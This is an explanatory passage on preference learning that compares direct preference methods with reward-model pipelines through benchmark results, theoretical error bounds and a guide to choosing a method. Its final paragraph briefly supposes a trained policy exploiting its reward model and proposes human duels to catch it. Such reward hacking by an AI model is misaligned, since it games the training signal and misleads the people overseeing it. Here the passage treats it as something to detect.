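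| Tasks | Direct method | Reward model, IQL | Reward model, CQL | True reward, better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, running and hopping | 78.8 | 67.8 | 62.2 | 85.1 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 75.7 | 48.0 | 25.0 | 52.6 |
| Kitchen tasks | 51.0 | 44.1 | 13.2 | 54.7 |

Among the methods that didn't use the true reward, the direct method had the best average in each group. But a reward-model method did slightly better on three of the six walking, running and hopping datasets, so the direct method's lead in that group came from the other three.

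The direct method has its largest lead on the pen task, but we can learn little about reward models from that result. The two standard algorithms did worse than the direct method even when they had the true reward, so an inaccurate reward model can't be the main cause of the gap. An and colleagues suspect that these algorithms struggle to control a hand that moves in 24 independent ways. The data also included human demonstrations, which may have favoured a method that copies actions from good clips.

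The reward model combined with CQL did much worse with simulated answers than with human ones. The source of the answers can therefore affect the comparison between methods, and a method that does better in a simulated test may not do better with people. An and colleagues also mention that their method does not account for wrong answers.

### When each route should do better

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compared direct preference optimisation with the reward-model pipeline mathematically. With unlimited comparisons and perfect training, the result depends on what the two models are able to represent:

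| | Reward model can express the judge's preferences | Reward model is too limited |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the best behaviour** | Both are optimal | Direct method does at least as well |
| **Policy is too limited** | Pipeline does at least as well | Either may do better |

When only the policy is too limited, the pipeline learns the true reward and then finds the best policy within those limits. The direct method fits the policy to the stored choices, and the policy that fits them best may not have the highest reward. Collecting new comparisons during training doesn't always fix this. When only the reward model is too limited, the pipeline trains a capable policy towards the wrong goal, while the direct method can still learn the right policy from the comparisons.

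The pipeline can also have a lower error when the number of comparisons is limited. Shi and colleagues constructed a problem where the error of the direct method is at least of the order of d/n, where d is the number of features in a run and n the number of comparisons. A reward model that selects a few important features can reduce this to the order of k ln d / n, where k is the number of features that affect the judge's choice. With 1,000 features, 5 of which affect the choice, and 1,000 comparisons, the two expressions are 1 and about 0.035.

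Reaching this rate requires fitting the reward model by searching every set of five features, about 8 trillion in all. A more practical method has a bound of √(k ln d / n), or about 0.19, which is still well below 1. With 100,000 comparisons, however, the practical bound is 0.019 and the direct method's lower limit is 0.01, so the theory no longer shows an advantage for the reward model. All these figures leave out constants.

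*DDO-RM* (2026) favours learning a reward model first because it can then evaluate new candidates, but cautions that the separation results are deliberately simplified. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that neither approach is better in general. Which one works better depends on how much data there is, what the models can express and which assumptions are wrong.

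None of this applies directly to duels between whole policies, because the maze search collects human answers about each new policy instead of fitting a policy to stored answers.

### Choosing a method

The table compares duels between policies, methods that fit a policy to stored comparisons, and reward models:

| | Duels between policies | Stored comparisons | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of parameters** | Best below about a hundred | Can be very large if the stored runs cover the needed behaviour | Can be very large |
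| **Cost of a run** | Can be high, since 1,000 duels use at most 2,000 runs | Can be very high, since training needs no new runs | Should be low, since training may take millions of steps |
| **Cost of a judgment** | Should be low | Can be high | Can be high |
| **Scoring quality step by step** | Not needed | Usually needed in some form, because the methods add up or average over actions | Needed, unless the model takes in longer stretches of the run |
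| **Later reuse of answers** | Little | Can train other policies on the same data | Can score new runs and sometimes help with related tasks |

The rows can favor different methods. An exoskeleton gait has few parameters, which suits duels, but someone has to walk for each answer, so answers take effort to collect. Scoring whole gaits is a reasonable compromise, because the score carries information from one gait to similar ones without requiring anyone to work out which step was good. The robot hand needs a large policy, so duels alone would take too many answers. If its runs are slow or might break it, the number of runs needed to train on a reward model is also a problem. Stored comparisons are then the better choice, provided that the stored runs include good ones.

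The designers can also divide their budget of answers. With 1,000, they could fit a reward model to 815 and keep 185 for duels between the trained policy and the one it would replace. If the trained policy wins 70% of its duels, 185 are enough to confirm at the 95% level that people prefer it. If it exploits the reward model in a way that people can see, the duels should reveal the problem.
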